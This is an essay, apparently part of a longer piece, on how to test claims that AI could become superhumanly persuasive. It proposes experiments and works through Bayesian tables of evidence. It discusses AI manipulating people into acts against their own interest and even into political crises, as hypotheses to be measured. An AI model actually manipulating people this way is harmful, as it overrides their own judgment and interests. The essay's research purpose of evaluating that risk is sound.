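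Researchers could ask a strong AI to talk a much weaker one into breaking a rule, and run thousands of trials, restarting the weaker AI after each attempt. If the success rate levelled off while the gap in ability kept growing, that would be some evidence of a ceiling on persuasion. It would be weak evidence about people, though, because the weaker AI's makers may have trained it to follow almost any request, or to refuse certain requests whatever the argument.

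With human targets, researchers could vary how much help people get in resisting persuasion, from none to a warning, a day's training or their own AI adviser. If a persuader's ability can overcome resistance, this help should make less difference as the persuader improves.

Tests would also have to separate skill from people's beliefs about the speaker. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This advantage comes from believing that the speaker is an AI, so there is no reason to expect it to grow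 as AI becomes more intelligent, and it may shrink if people come to think that AI can change its mind.

Linch (2026) holds in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI's social influence is within the human range today but reasonably likely to exceed it in the near future. This view is easier to test than a claim about a distant superintelligence, because several generations of models with no further gains would count against it.

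Some tests would be unethical regardless of the persuader's ability, such as trying to talk volunteers out of their life savings. Researchers could instead try to talk them out of £5, then £50, then £500 of prize money, and measure how quickly the success rate falls as the stake grows. With its staff's consent, a company could also spend a year trying to get them to break a harmless rule, much as many firms already send their staff fake scam emails. These tests would involve higher stakes than a change of opinion, but they wouldn't show whether people could be talked into serious losses. Neither side should assume that an experiment too unethical to run would have supported its view.

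### When "a smarter system would succeed" is a fair reply

People who explain a failure by saying that a smarter system would have succeeded are sometimes right. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes a bet the chess master David Levy made in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1978 it would have been fair to say that a better program would win, because results against other players showed how good a program was. People making that claim could have named the rating a program would need to beat Levy.

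The same reply is fair about persuasion if its defender has a similarly independent measure of intelligence and says how much more of it the AI needs. The defender might predict that a model with a certain score on unrelated tests will get half of a group of volunteers to choose £5 over £10. If a model reaches that score and nearly all the volunteers still choose £10, the prediction has failed. If the defender raises the required score after each failure, the claim can't be tested.

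The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that every calculation of what it can't do will be "moot". Defenders of claims about superhuman manipulation could use this forecast to excuse any failure by a present system. But the project also expects progress to be continuous, though very fast, so there should be a stage, however short, when AI is only somewhat better than the best human manipulators. Defenders could say what tests should show at that stage. If it lasts only a few weeks, there may not be time to run the tests, and the claim would depend on the argument that AI will improve itself that quickly.

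Sceptics can also protect their view from a failed test. If an AI beats people, they can say that people using the same AI would have done as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this credits humans with every improvement in AI. Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone in chess, but the essay says the human became useless around 2013. A researcher can test the sceptics' defence by comparing the AI alone with a person and the AI working together. The defence fails if the person adds nothing.

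AGI Friday concedes in a footnote that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence, so its scepticism about forecasting covers only the next few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers who warmed to their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. That is honest, but if a disappointing model doesn't support the thesis, then by Bayes' rule an impressive one can't be evidence against it. Their specific predictions about forecasting and persuasion are therefore much easier to test than their general view.

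### What one result does to two claims

A single result, such as the AI's lead over champion debaters, can strongly support a weak claim but hardly affect a strong one. Suppose someone considers three possibilities. All the probabilities here are illustrative.

| Possibility | Probability before the result | Chance of the result if true | Probability after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a superintelligence could not shift opinions more than the best humans can | 50% | 5% | 8% |
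| It could, but it could not manipulate everyone into everything | 49% | 60% | 90% |
| It could manipulate anyone into anything | 1% | 60% | 2% |

The 5% allows for the chance that the experiment was misleading. The other two possibilities both get 60%, because an AI that will eventually reach a limit and one that never will could look the same today. The total probability of the result is:

> 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.325

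The weak claim, that a superintelligence could shift opinions more than the best humans can, is true in both of the last two cases. Its new probability is:

> (0.49 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.60) / 0.325 ≈ 92%

For the strongest claim, it is:

> (0.01 × 0.60) / 0.325 ≈ 1.8%

The probability of the weak claim has risen from 50% to 92%, and that of the strongest claim from 1% to 1.8%. The strongest claim gained only because the result made the first possibility much less likely. Its odds against limited superhuman persuasion are still 1 to 49, so more experiments of this kind could not raise it above 2%.

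A believer might have started with 40% for the strongest claim and 10% for limited superhuman persuasion. The same calculation would raise the strongest claim to 74%, and the believer might feel vindicated, but the odds of the strongest claim against the limited one would still be 4 to 1.

To change those odds, researchers need a test whose result is more likely under one possibility than the other. Suppose a present-day AI tries to persuade a forewarned bank manager to open the vault. Someone might give it a 2% chance of success if persuasion has limits and 5% if it has none, with both figures low because the AI is far from superintelligent. Success would multiply the odds that persuasion has no limits by 2.5, while failure would multiply them by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. One refusal should barely change a believer's mind, but repeated refusals should matter more as the AI improves.

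### Results that should change minds

The table applies this approach to the five claims about manipulation and to the critics' prediction about forecasting. The tests of political crises use games with human players because nobody should try to cause a real crisis.

| Claim | Should lower confidence | Should raise confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could shift an opinion in one conversation by more than the best humans can | Teams of debaters with prepared material catch up with the AI, and several new generations of models fail to regain the lead | Models held to human speed and message length begin to beat coached debaters |
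| It could get people to act against their own interest more often than a skilled human can | As models improve, they get people to choose £5 over £10 no more often than skilled humans do | The AI's lead over skilled humans grows with each generation and survives larger stakes |
| It could move a chosen individual who expects the attempt | Forewarned volunteers with a large bonus to lose refuse each new model as often as the last | New models win over volunteers whom researchers named beforehand and who had refused earlier models |
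| It could move a population against organised opposition | Over several months, a weaker AI arguing the other side cancels out a stronger one | The stronger AI keeps most of its effect against opponents with equal money and access to voters |
| It could produce a chosen political crisis on schedule | In long political games, stronger AIs bring about a crisis named in advance no more often than weaker ones | Stronger AIs do so more often, even as the games get longer and the opponents better |
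| Trained human teams with simple tools will keep pace with AI at forecasting politics | By mid-2028, AI has a clear lead over several rounds with the same questions and information | The tie lasts until then, although neither side can see the other's forecasts or market prices |
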